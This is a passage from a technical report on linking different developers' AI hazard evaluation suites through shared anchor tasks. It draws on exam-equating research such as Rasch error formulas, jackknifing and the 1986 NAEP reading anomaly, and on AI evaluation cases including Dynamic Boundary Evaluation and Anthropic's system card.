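AI developers have a reason to be careful with the miditest, however. Next year's students will be about as able as this year's, so a block of mid-difficulty anchors will still suit them, but AI models improve from one release to the next, so the same block may become too easy. The following table uses the Rasch formula to give the standard error of a model's estimated ability, in logits, for two blocks of 30 anchors with the same average difficulty. In one block, every task is at that difficulty. In the other, half the tasks are 2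 logits easier and half are 2 logits harder.

| Model's ability | All tasks of medium difficulty | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| At the middle of the block | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 2 logits above | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 logits above | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The medium block is clearly better for today's models but much worse for a model 3 logits stronger, because that model solves 95% of the tasks. A developer that wants to keep the same anchors for several releases should therefore choose tasks with a wider range of difficulty, mostly by including harder ones, and accept less precision now.

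### Two suites that test different skills

So far both suites have had the same mix of tasks, so an anchor block could copy it. *Linking Composite Scores* (Lin, Dorans and Weeks, 2016) examines tests that measure several skills and differ in content structure. It extends an earlier simulation by Lin and Dorans from groups of test-takers with equal ability to groups with unequal ability. It examines the effects of the anchor's length and how well the anchor represents the content, using three linear methods to link the scores (Tucker, Levine and chained linking).

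They advised against equating tests with different structures. An anchor is supposed to be a miniature of both tests, which is impossible if the tests differ in content. An inadequate anchor is likely to add further bias.

Suppose that developer A's biology suite is 80% laboratory troubleshooting and 20% agentic design, and that developer B's is the reverse. Model 1, which is better at troubleshooting, belongs to A, and Model 2 belongs to B. Each scores 57% on its own developer's suite and would score 43% on the other's. An analyst who has only the models' scores on their own suites and on a shared anchor block would make these predictions:

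| Mix of tasks in the block | Model 1 on suite B (true score 43%) | Model 2 on suite A (true score 43%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as suite A | 71% | 43% |
| Half and half | 57% | 57% |
| Same as suite B | 43% | 71% |

A block that copies one suite predicts scores on that suite correctly but is 28 points off on the other. The compromise block is about 15 points off on both. No mix predicts both suites correctly, and no single conversion turns scores on one suite into scores on the other. Model 1 scores 57% on suite A and 43% on suite B, while Model 2 scores the reverse.

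These models are an extreme case, since each leads by a full logit in its own skill. If Model 1 led by 1 logit in troubleshooting and by 0.8 in design, the half-and-half block would be wrong by only about 0.06 logits, or 1.5 percentage points. The choice between one block and several therefore depends on how strongly the two skills correlate across models. In *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, Dorans, Lin and colleagues treat the link as determined by this correlation and by how similar the tests are in composition. Developers could estimate the correlation for biology by running a dozen models on both kinds of task.

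Exam boards have a milder version of the problem when a test combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, describe a 2000 simulation by Tate in which scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.60, the anchor was multiple choice only, and the resulting link had a large bias. Multiple-choice anchors would be attractive for AI suites because a program can grade them, but long agentic tasks probably resemble multiple-choice questions even less than written answers do.

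With a separate block for each skill, the analyst could get both predictions right:

1. Every developer runs its model on a troubleshooting block and a design block, so each model has two ability estimates.
2. Each developer sorts its own tasks into the two skills and reports a score for each.
3. The analyst links the suites one skill at a time, then combines the predictions in the proportions of the suite in question.

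In the example this gives 43% in both cases. *Simple-Structure Multidimensional Item Response Theory Equating for Multidimensional Tests* (Kim, Lee and Kolen, 2019) developed a framework for exams along these lines. "Simple structure" means that each question measures just one of the skills. Researchers have also proposed adding a second anchor when a single one only weakly measures what the tests measure. They had done little to compare such proposals before *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test* evaluated three methods.

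Simple structure is a doubtful assumption for agentic design tasks. A model can fail one because it lacks the biology knowledge, plans badly or can't operate the software. Two models could therefore get the same score on the design block for different reasons, and score quite differently on a suite with harder software. Adding a block for tool use would help, but every extra block takes up testing effort, and splitting 30 anchors into two blocks of 15 raises the standard error for each skill from 0.37 to 0.52 logits.

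This also gives two comparisons instead of one. If model 1 is ahead in troubleshooting and behind in design, someone still has to decide which skill matters more for the hazard, because the statistics don't show that. Where two suites have no skill in common, the models can be compared only on the blocks. The blocks are then a short common exam, and developers might as well publish the scores on it directly.

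### Models that outgrow the block

A block that suits today's AI models may soon be too easy, as LAB-Bench and WMDP became. School testing faces a similar problem in vertical scaling, which puts tests for successive levels, such as grades, on one scale. *Research on the Representativeness of the Anchor Items in Test Linking*, a literature review, notes that "representative" means something different in vertical scaling than in equating. Anchors between two levels have to suit test-takers at both.

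Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, selects anchors by how a panel of models does on them. The panel consisted of nine downloadable models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks covered four behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests
- answering harmless requests that look harmful
- following instructions with constraints
- resisting sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong

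Each model attempted each task 40 times. The researchers kept a task only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 anchors for each behaviour. They preferred this rule to a filter on the panel's average pass rate because a task can have a usable-looking average even when the results give very little information about its difficulty. For example, if eight models always pass a task and the ninth always fails, the average is 89%.

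The rule works only for models whose ability falls within the panel's range, and the researchers write that such coverage is "not guaranteed for future models". They tested five models from families outside the panel on all four behaviours. In 7 of the 20 cases the model's ability was outside the panel's range, and in six of those it was above the range. These models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they were not more advanced in any general sense.

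Falcon-H1R-7B was the most extreme model, with an ability of 3.60 logits at refusing harmful requests, compared with 1.05 for the best panel model. A shorter version of the test, which picks anchors to suit each model, gave 4.91. Its ability at answering harmless requests was −2.20, below the whole panel, so a single scale for both behaviours would have hidden what was unusual about it.

When a model falls outside the range, the method searches for new tasks that the model passes about half the time. The nine panel models then attempt these tasks, which places the tasks on the existing scale. The researchers completed this for six of the seven cases, and the new estimates differed from those based on the full anchor set by 0.01 to 0.38 logits. Falcon's estimate fell from 3.60 to 3.28. However, the difficulty estimates for the new tasks are probably rough, because by the Rasch formula the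 best panel model would pass a task of difficulty 3.60 only 7% of the time, or about 3 times in 40 attempts.

A biology block would be harder to extend, since experts would have to write the new tasks and every developer would have to run them. A strict 20–80% rule would also discard the tasks that no current model can solve, which will be needed to test the next models. The custodian could keep those tasks and calibrate them once a model starts to solve them, as long as that model also takes the older anchors and fails more than a few of them.

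### Tasks that favour particular models

An anchor can have the right content and difficulty and still be unusually easy for one developer's models, and the panel results show signs of this. When the researchers removed one of the nine models and recalibrated the tasks, the median change in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 logits and the largest 5% of changes exceeded 0.34 to 0.52 logits, with both figures depending on the behaviour. The median changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance alone would produce if the Rasch formula were correct. The models' positions moved by at most 0.08 logits, probably because errors on hundreds of anchors largely cancel out, though they would cancel less in a block of 30.

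*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction. Anchors from either task alone would have clearly favored one model even though the two were nearly level overall, much as Ho and colleagues' formula mispredicted Claude and Gemini models on coding and image benchmarks.

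Some of the differences depended on which letter was the correct answer, not on subject matter. Two variants of the Mistral 7B model scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous changes to names. One was about 30 percentage points better on questions where the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better where it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost overall from such tendencies and removed that amount from its score. Two models whose totals differed by 14 answers then moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

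In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when the researchers scored the models on the letter of the answer than on its text. Multiple-choice anchors should therefore have their correct answers spread evenly across the letters, or not use letters. The evidence comes from general reasoning questions and openly available models, so the effect may be smaller or larger in hazard suites.

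Analysts can also look for the favouring tasks directly. The testing literature speaks of differential item functioning when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used it to pick anchors from 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, which they gave to 61 configurations of AI models. They needed prompts that were equally hard to refuse safely in every language, and chose them as follows:

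1. Drop prompts that drew a safe response less than 5% or more than 95% of the time.
2. For each remaining prompt, estimate its difficulty and slope in English and in each other language, and calculate Lord's chi-square. This statistic is large when the two sets of estimates differ by more than their uncertainty would explain.
3. Average the statistic across languages and keep the 40 prompts with the lowest values.

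Zhang and colleagues call the method a heuristic, so they let the anchors' difficulties vary slightly between languages instead of fixing them as equal. They also tested it in a simulation with differences they had built in.

For a shared anchor block, the groups would be developers instead of languages. The analyst would test whether a task is harder for A's models than for B's models of similar overall ability. This test needs more models than most developers would supply. Even the 61 configurations came from only 16 base models run at different settings. With three or four models from each developer, the test would detect only very large differences.

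The statistic also can't detect a bias that all the anchors share equally, because it only finds tasks that behave differently from the other anchors. If every anchor favours developer A by the same amount, the advantage looks like ability. Detecting this bias requires a comparison with something outside the block, such as running A's model on a sample of B's own tasks.

Picking the most stable tasks can also leave anchors that no longer match the suite's content. If textbook questions behave the same way for every developer's models and laboratory questions do not, filtering for stability will leave mostly textbook questions. An analyst can reduce this problem by filtering within each skill and keeping a fixed number of anchors from each. If few laboratory questions pass, the developers' models probably differ in the skill the anchors are supposed to compare, and the analyst should report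 a wider margin of error instead of replacing those questions with easier ones.

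## How many shared tasks are needed

Dropping anchors that favour one developer's models shortens the anchor block, which makes the link less certain. Exam boards have a long-standing rule for the minimum length. Moses gives it as at least 20 questions or 20% of the test and credits it to Angoff, who wrote the 1971 edition of the same handbook chapter. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, credit it to Coffman (1971) and state it more strictly, as 20 questions or 20% of the test, whichever is larger. Under their version, a hazard suite of 300 tasks would need 60 anchors, twice as many as in the example used so far.

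### What studies of exams have found

Only a few studies have tested the rule, and their results don't point to 20 as a clear minimum. Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Hills and colleagues, which used tests with 45 unshared questions. Anchors of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 questions all worked well, but an anchor of five did not.

In *The Effect of Anchor Length and Equating Method on the Accuracy*, Yang and Houang (1996) drew shorter tests at random from two versions of a minimum competency exam, which had 197 and 203 questions. The two versions shared 145 questions, and a person's score on these could stand in for true ability. Results tended to be more accurate with more anchors under all three methods they used. Weber and colleagues describe the same study as finding similar results for 12, 20 and 30 anchors in a 60-question test. Both accounts could be right if the gain from 12 to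 30 was small.

Simulations also favour longer anchors. In *A Comparison of the Frequency Estimation and Chained Equipercentile Methods*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2006) ran 500 simulations with 2,000 test-takers for each version of a 60-question mathematics test. Cutting the shared questions from 20 to 12 tended to increase both bias and random error for all the methods they tried. But errors tended to grow when they doubled the test to 120 questions and the anchor to 24, perhaps because the same 2,000 people were spread over more possible scores. *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results* (Ricker and von Davier, 2007) found that bias tended to increase as the anchor got shorter, though two versions of poststratification were less sensitive to this than the other methods.

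Some large testing programmes may use more anchors than they need. Wang, Qian and Lee (2013), in *Exploring Alternative Test Form Linking Designs With Modified Equating Sample Size*, removed part of the data from two versions of a large-scale test. This left about 1,000 people answering each anchor question instead of 2,000, and each sample of people answering half as many anchor questions. Neither version's results changed enough to matter in practice. The programme linked its tests to a bank of questions with known difficulties, which may have made it less dependent on any one anchor.

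The largest study is also the most useful for AI suites, because it varied the gap in ability between the two groups. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, split each of 1,000 real Cambridge exams into two overlapping versions, with 18% to 40% of each version shared. Every candidate had taken the whole exam, so the correct conversion between versions was known. Benton and Carroll then hid half of the data, applied 69 linking methods and measured each conversion's error as a percentage of the maximum mark.

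With 2,000 candidates per version and a large ability gap (about 0.8 standard deviations on average), the median error of basic poststratification was 6.5% with the shortest anchor and 3.3% with the longest. When the groups were equally able, the error was about 0.5% with the shortest anchor, and the longest reduced it by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 candidates and a large gap, the longest anchor reduced the error only from 8.1% to 6.8%. The errors of a method that used the Rasch model varied much less, often by one percentage point or less between conditions. Benton and Carroll consider this method a good default. They caution against close comparisons between anchor lengths, since they drew the anchors for each length separately.

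These versions averaged only 17 to 20 questions, so the anchors probably had about three to eight, far fewer than 20. The links still worked tolerably when the groups were similar or the method was suitable. AI models from different developers may not be similar. Wang, Lee and colleagues call a gap of 0.25 standard deviations between groups of students very large. Benton and Carroll's widest gap was three times that.

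All these studies also had many test-takers. Weber and colleagues simulated tests of 20 to 80 questions, in which 5% to 25% of the questions were anchors. Longer tests and larger shares of anchors both improved the ability estimates, with diminishing returns, and one could partly make up for the other. Samples of fewer than 100 people were too small.

Even "small samples" in exam research usually include dozens of people. The National Council on Measurement in Education's bibliography, *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), lists a 2011 study by Kim, Livingston and Lewis that covered samples of 50 or fewer. The study used collateral information (information from outside the sample) to make up for the missing data. This made the link less accurate for one new exam version that was much harder than the version it replaced. An analyst who assumes that two developers' hazard suites are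 about equally hard takes a similar risk.

### Error from the choice of tasks

A link between two models has two kinds of error, and running the models more often reduces only one of them.

Link error comes from which tasks happened to be in the block. Suppose Model 1 leads Model 2 by one logit on average over all the tasks that could have served as anchors. On one anchor the lead may be 1.5 logits, because Model 1's training data covered the topic well, and on another only 0.6. The difference between the lead on an anchor and the average lead is that anchor's shift. If the shifts are independent of each other, then for n anchors

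link error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the shifts. A value of 0.4 logits for s would mean that, at success rates near 50%, about two-thirds of the shifts are smaller than 10 percentage points. The link error is then:

- 0.18 logits for 5 anchors, or 4.5 percentage points
- 0.09 logits for 20 anchors, or 2 points
- 0.06 logits for 50 anchors, or 1.5 points

The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration, and shifts between AI models may be larger. Luo and colleagues compared two Mistral variants and found shifts of about one logit that depended only on which letter was the correct answer. If s is 1, the link error for 20 anchors is 0.22 logits. Anchors can also share a shift. If five questions cover the same laboratory technique and one developer's model does unusually well on that technique, the five reduce the link error little more than one question would.

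Exam researchers estimate link error from the data by a method called jackknifing:

1. Split the anchors into groups, for example ten pairs.
2. Leave out one pair and recalculate the link from the other 18 anchors.
3. Put that pair back and leave out the next, until every pair has been left out once.
4. Calculate the error from how much the ten results differ.

Haberman, Lee and Qian (2009), in *Jackknifing Techniques for Evaluation of Equating Accuracy*, explain how to apply jackknifing to the choice of both anchors and test-takers. Lu, Haberman and colleagues (2015), in *Use of Jackknifing to Evaluate Effects of Anchor Item Selection on Equating*, applied it to two sets of real exam data and found that the choice of anchors can have rather large effects. Adding test-takers does not eliminate these effects, although Lu and colleagues expect adding anchors to reduce them. An analyst could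 jackknife an AI anchor block without extra testing, since the method needs only the result for each task.

### Error from chance

Sampling error comes from luck in the answers. A model that solves half of all tasks of a certain kind may solve 8 out of 20 on one occasion and 12 on another. If a model tries n anchors once each and succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its ability is 2/√n logits. A comparison has this error for both models, so

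sampling error = √(4/n + 4/n) = √(8/n)

For 20 anchors this is 0.63 logits, or 16 percentage points. For 100 anchors it is 0.28 logits, or 7 points.

Exam boards have much less sampling error because they compare group averages. The table gives both errors for an anchor of 20 tasks and shifts with a spread of 0.4 logits. The student figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of one logit in ability within each group.

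| Comparison | Link error (logits) | Sampling error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 2,000 students | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Two groups of 50 students | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Two AI models, one attempt per task | 0.09 | 0.63 |

For large groups, sampling error averages out, and most of the remaining error is link error, which comes from the choice of questions. Twenty questions are usually enough to keep link error small, which is probably why the rule has lasted. The rule doesn't apply to single models, where sampling error is seven times as large as link error. The 20% version is even less relevant, because the length of a suite doesn't affect the comparison when each developer runs only one model.

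In the earlier example, Model 1 solved 50% of the anchors and Model 2 solved 30%, which is 10 and 6 tasks if there are 20 anchors. Two equally able models that each solve 40% on average would differ by four or more tasks about a quarter of the time. The calculation predicted that Model 1 would score 78% on suite 2. With 20 anchors and a suite of 300 tasks, the range within two standard errors of that prediction is 48% to 93%. With 100 anchors, it would still be 65% to 87%.

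### What repeated attempts repair

A developer can run its model on the same anchors again, much as an exam board can add students. If each model tries each of n anchors k times, the squared sampling error falls from 8/n to 8/(nk), while the link error stays the same. This table combines the two errors, again for a spread of 0.4 logits and success rates near 50%. The last column shows the link error alone, which remains even after unlimited attempts.

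| Anchors | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Running 20 anchors five times gives almost the same precision as running 100 anchors once (0.30 against 0.29), and developers would have to keep only a fifth as many tasks secret. Repeated attempts are therefore an easy way to make up for having few anchors, at least at first. After about 50 attempts per task, the error from chance variation between attempts is as small as the error from the choice of tasks, and from then on adding tasks helps more than adding attempts.

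This calculation is optimistic for tasks that a model either always or never solves. Suppose two models each always solve half of 20 anchors and never solve the rest, and the tasks one solves are unrelated to the tasks the other solves. Running them again would give the same scores, but the difference between their scores would still depend on which 20 tasks were in the block. Its typical error would be 16 percentage points, the same as for single attempts at tasks that each model has a 50% chance of solving.

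Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model solved all 35 of the public hacking challenges that the company ran from the Cybench benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. Those 350 runs show that the model's ability is far above the difficulty of these tasks, but not how far above.

Attempts at different tasks can also be less independent than they look. Anthropic tested whether the model could exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. The model received 50 categories of crashes and made five attempts starting from each, for 250 in total. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, even when the attempts started from different categories.

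Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. Claude Mythos Preview still did better than the company's earlier models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had when the two bugs were included. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were removed. Claude Mythos Preview used four different bugs in all. The test therefore measured what the models could do with a handful of bugs, and another 250 attempts would mostly have made that measurement more precise.

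A test with more tasks needs fewer repeats of each one. Anthropic also ran CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws, and tried each task only once. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, each with a sampling error of about one percentage point if the tasks are independent. Developers can't build a set of secret hazardous tasks that large, because experts have to write them and someone has to keep them secure.

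### Why long tasks are scarce

Long tasks, in which a model works for many steps without help, may be the most informative for hazards like cyber attacks, but they are also the hardest to provide in large numbers. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has 228 tasks, and only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. A block of 20 anchors of that length would need four times as many long tasks as the suite has.

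Using all five as anchors would give a link error of 0.18 logits and, with one attempt per model, a sampling error of 1.26 logits. With ten attempts each, the combined error is 0.44 logits. Two models would then have to differ by about 0.9 logits, for example with success rates of 61% and 39%, for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Smaller differences, which may well matter for a safety decision, would go undetected.

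Writing more of these tasks is slow. If one expert works through each task to confirm that it can be solved and to time it, 20 tasks of 16 hours take 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Designing the tasks and building their software environments would take more time. Each developer would then have to run them. Running 20 anchors ten times on each of five models would take 1,000 long runs, and people may have to check some results by hand.

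Partial credit gets more information from each run. In the Firefox test, a model got half marks for causing a controlled crash and full marks for running its own code. A long task could have five or ten such stages, but they would add less information than the same number of separate tasks. A model that fails early may never reach the later stages, and all the stages share whatever makes the task unusually easy or hard for one developer's models.

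Short anchor tasks would cost less to run, but they would not represent a suite of long ones. A block could instead contain 50 short tasks and five long ones, with a separate comparison for each kind. If each model tried the short tasks five times and the long ones ten times, the error would be 0.19 logits for the short tasks and 0.44 for the long ones. A single combined score would hide the greater uncertainty about the long tasks.

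### Anthropic's join between internal and public tests

Anthropic has linked its private tests to a public scale, but the small overlap between them limited the result. It wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic adapted the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026.

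Anthropic combined its internal results with Epoch AI's public ones, including scores for other companies' models, and fitted one difficulty scale to all of them. The combined dataset had about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic counted different configurations of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models.

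Anthropic wrote that the join between the two halves relied on "a small number of overlapping evaluations and models". It called the join sparse and warned that its own scores were not directly comparable with those in the public index. A day after publication, it revised the section to distinguish its own version, the Anthropic ECI, from Epoch AI's.

A weak join probably matters less for Anthropic's purpose than for linking different developers' hazard suites, because Anthropic can still compare its own models on the internal benchmarks they share. But a comparison with a competitor's model that has taken only public tests would include all of the join's error.

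Claude Mythos Preview's score also had a wide margin of error, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it and few were near its level. Anthropic estimated the margins by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This resembles jackknifing, but it needs a correction. For a simple average, the standard deviation of the results would be only about half the true standard error, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the published margins are probably too narrow.

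Anthropic then found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the recent period. It reports that this ratio was relatively stable when it left out families of benchmarks or groups of models. Even so, it considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could have made Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It kept the mix of tests it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

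## How position, setup and awareness of being tested change the results

The linking calculations use the same difficulty for an anchor task in every suite that contains it. Identical wording does not guarantee that the difficulty stays the same, because a task's place in the test, the time allowed, the tools available and how it is graded all affect the chance of success. If one developer's conditions make the anchors harder, its model looks less able than it is, and adding tasks or attempts would not correct the error.

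American testing officials ran into this problem in 1986, with a national reading test that reused questions from two years before.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students aged 9, 13 and 17 in reading, mathematics and other subjects, and compares them with students of the same age in earlier years. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which has run the tests since 1983, reused reading questions from the 1984 test in the 1986 test. These questions linked the results from the two years, as anchor tasks would link the results from two test suites.

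According to the 1986 results, 17-year-olds had become much worse readers in two years. Nine-year-olds also did worse, though by less, and 13-year-olds did slightly better. Haertel (2016), who had led the official review, wrote in the history *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the drop among 17-year-olds was too drastic to be credible.

Officials doubted the results from the start. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, argued that everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size. The results for 13-year-olds and for the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in their own reading scores. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends and looked for a cause.

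Several things had changed between the two tests:

- ETS had planned to test all three age groups in a single period in the spring, instead of at three points in the school year, and to define the age groups differently, according to Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*.
- Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and had to answer more background questions.
- The shared questions appeared at different places in the booklets and among different questions.

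ETS was the first to investigate. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not tell whether one or more of the design changes had caused the drop, or how large the effect of those changes was, because everyone tested in 1986 had taken the changed test and there was no comparison group. Officials also considered the Challenger space shuttle explosion as a possible cause, since some students had taken the test that day.

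The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that most of the panel thought the changes in design and administration were the most likely cause. The panel also found a much wider gap between strong and weak students in 1986 than in 1984. The earlier date and the extra questions may have hurt weaker students most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. School reforms in 1983 may have led more students to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed.

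Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. She attributed it to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades, which may have harmed weaker nine-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large drop in two years. The two tests could not settle the argument, because a real decline among weaker students and a test that had become harder for them would produce similar scores.

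NAEP therefore ran an experiment in 1988, giving the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to students from the same population, so any difference in results, apart from chance, had to come from the tests.

*'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported ETS's new analysis, which found that average reading ability had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had returned to the 1984 level by 1988. The analysis attributed the apparent collapse mainly to the changed context of the 1984 questions. A small decline remained, so Chall may have been partly right. However, a recovery within two years does not fit a slow change in teaching very well. ETS still did not consider the results fully understood. In *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (1992), Zwick, who had worked on both ETS reports,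 attributed the drop only "in part" to the order and context of the questions.

NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its trend report. The analysis ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Under its new contract, ETS already had to field-test any new design before adopting it.

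### How testing programmes control for position and context

Exam researchers call a change in a question's difficulty due to its place in the test a position effect. Context effect is a broader term that also covers the influence of the surrounding questions. Ong (2019), in *Are All Cognitive Items Equally Prone to Position Effects?*, gave two groups the same questions in different orders on two low-stakes tests. Questions became harder when they came later, especially easy questions and long ones. The number of answer options, the presence of a graphic and the mental effort a question required did not clearly change the size of the effect.

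If the anchor questions come first in one exam and last in another, and are 0.3 logits harder at the end, the group that took them last would look 0.3 logits less able. Near a 50% success rate, that is a difference of about 7 percentage points. The effect varies between questions, so an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. It might also be larger for a block of long tasks than for a block of short ones.

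The simplest precaution is to put shared questions at about the same position in each version. NAEP also keeps them in blocks of questions that always appear together. Its technical guide *Context Effects* warns that when measuring small changes over time, changes in context and time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors. It advises using identical test forms, timings and conditions. NAEP assumes that its estimate of a question's difficulty is valid only in the context where it measured it, so it releases and replaces only a few blocks after each assessment, leaving most of the old ones unchanged.

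Testing programmes can also balance the order in which blocks of questions appear. In ETS's design for NAEP, each block appeared at the beginning, middle and end of different booklets, and every pair of blocks appeared together in at least one. Staff handed out the booklets in rotation, so each version went to a similar group of students. This spreads position effects evenly over the blocks within one year's test. ETS used balanced booklets in both 1984 and 1986 and the anomaly still occurred, so the design did not protect the comparison between years.

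Putting an external anchor last keeps it from affecting students' answers to the main questions, but students may be tired when they reach it, especially after a long main test.

A programme that has to change its procedures can measure the effect with a bridge study, which runs the old and new procedures at the same time. NAEP did this in 2004, when it updated its long-running trend tests. Among other changes, it stopped using tape recordings to pace students through the questions, dropped "I don't know" as an answer option and removed science questions from the booklets. NAEP kept the science questions in the old version for the bridge study, even though it no longer needed their results, because removing them would have changed the context of the reading and mathematics questions. Scores on the old and new versions differed by only a few points.

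When NAEP can test equivalent random samples of students, it prefers to link two tests through those samples rather than through shared questions. The link then doesn't depend on a question being equally hard in two contexts. AI developers could get the same benefit from the calibration panel described earlier, in which every developer runs the same downloadable models on its own suite. Copies of a model match each other more closely than random samples of students do, if every developer runs the copies the same way.

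### When order can matter for an AI model

Many position effects should disappear if a developer starts every task in a fresh session, with a clean copy of any software the model works with and no earlier tasks in its context window (the text it can use at one time). The model then can't tire or learn from practice, so a task is equally hard whether the developer runs it first or last.

Order can matter again if tasks share something:

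- **A context window.** A developer may put several questions in one prompt to save money. The earlier questions and the model's answers to them are then part of the input for the next one. They may contain a useful hint, or an error that the model repeats. If two developers place the same anchor after different questions of their own, its context differs between their suites much as it differed between the two NAEP tests.
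- **An environment.** In an agentic test, a model may leave behind files, passwords or installed programs that make the next task easier, or use up disk space that the next task needs.
- **A budget.** With a single limit on time or text for a whole suite, the last tasks get whatever is left. A separate limit for each task avoids this. NAEP's tape recordings served the same purpose, since they prevented students from spending too long on one question.
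- **The model's own notes.** Some systems can save information from one session and use it in the next. The developer would have to switch this off or erase the notes between tasks.

The date of a run can also affect its results, even when every session is fresh. If a task allows web searches, the search results may change from month to month, and a developer may update the model or the software around it between the anchor run and the main run. Developers should therefore run the anchors and their own tasks close together in time, on the same frozen version of the model and software.

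Exam results don't show how large these effects would be in AI suites. Ong's questions became harder for people when they appeared later in the test, but people can tire or lose interest, and a model given 20 questions in one prompt is in a different situation. A developer can measure the effect directly by running the anchors in fresh sessions and then again within its usual sequence of tasks. This is a small bridge study, and it has an advantage over the 1988 experiment because exactly the same model takes both versions.

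The number of runs depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. If the model solves about half the tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is √(8/N) logits, where N is the number of runs in each condition. With 30 anchors, seven attempts per anchor in each condition would detect a difference of about 0.4 logits at two standard errors, and 27 attempts would detect 0.2 logits. It would usually be cheaper to use a fresh session for every task than to measure the effect of not doing so.

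### The larger effect of setup

Developers' test setups differ far more than exam halls, which may vary in temperature or noise. A setup includes the scaffold (the software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results), the tools themselves, the limits on time and text, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the grader. One developer's model may have a web browser and five attempts, while another's has no browser and fewer attempts.

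The virology scores at the start of this report give some idea of how much question format can matter. o3 scored 0.60 logits lower in SecureBio's harder format than in OpenAI's single-answer format, and o1 scored 0.98 lower, although a slightly different set of questions may account for part of this. The two models were level in the single-answer format, but o3 led by 0.38 logits in the harder one. Subtracting a fixed penalty for the harder format from OpenAI's scores would have missed that lead.

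Other parts of the setup affect models unequally. The table below uses the two models from the worked example, which solve 50% and 30% of the anchors. Each model's true ability is the same in every row, and all anchors are equally difficult. Leads are in logits, and a negative lead means Model 2 appears stronger.

| Setup | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1's lead if both developers use this setup | Model 1's lead if only Model 2's developer does |
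|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no refusals, accurate grader | 50% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds | 97% | 83% | 1.83 | −1.60 |
| The model refuses a fifth of the tasks, and refusals count as failures | 40% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| The grader accepts a tenth of the wrong answers | 55% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.53 |

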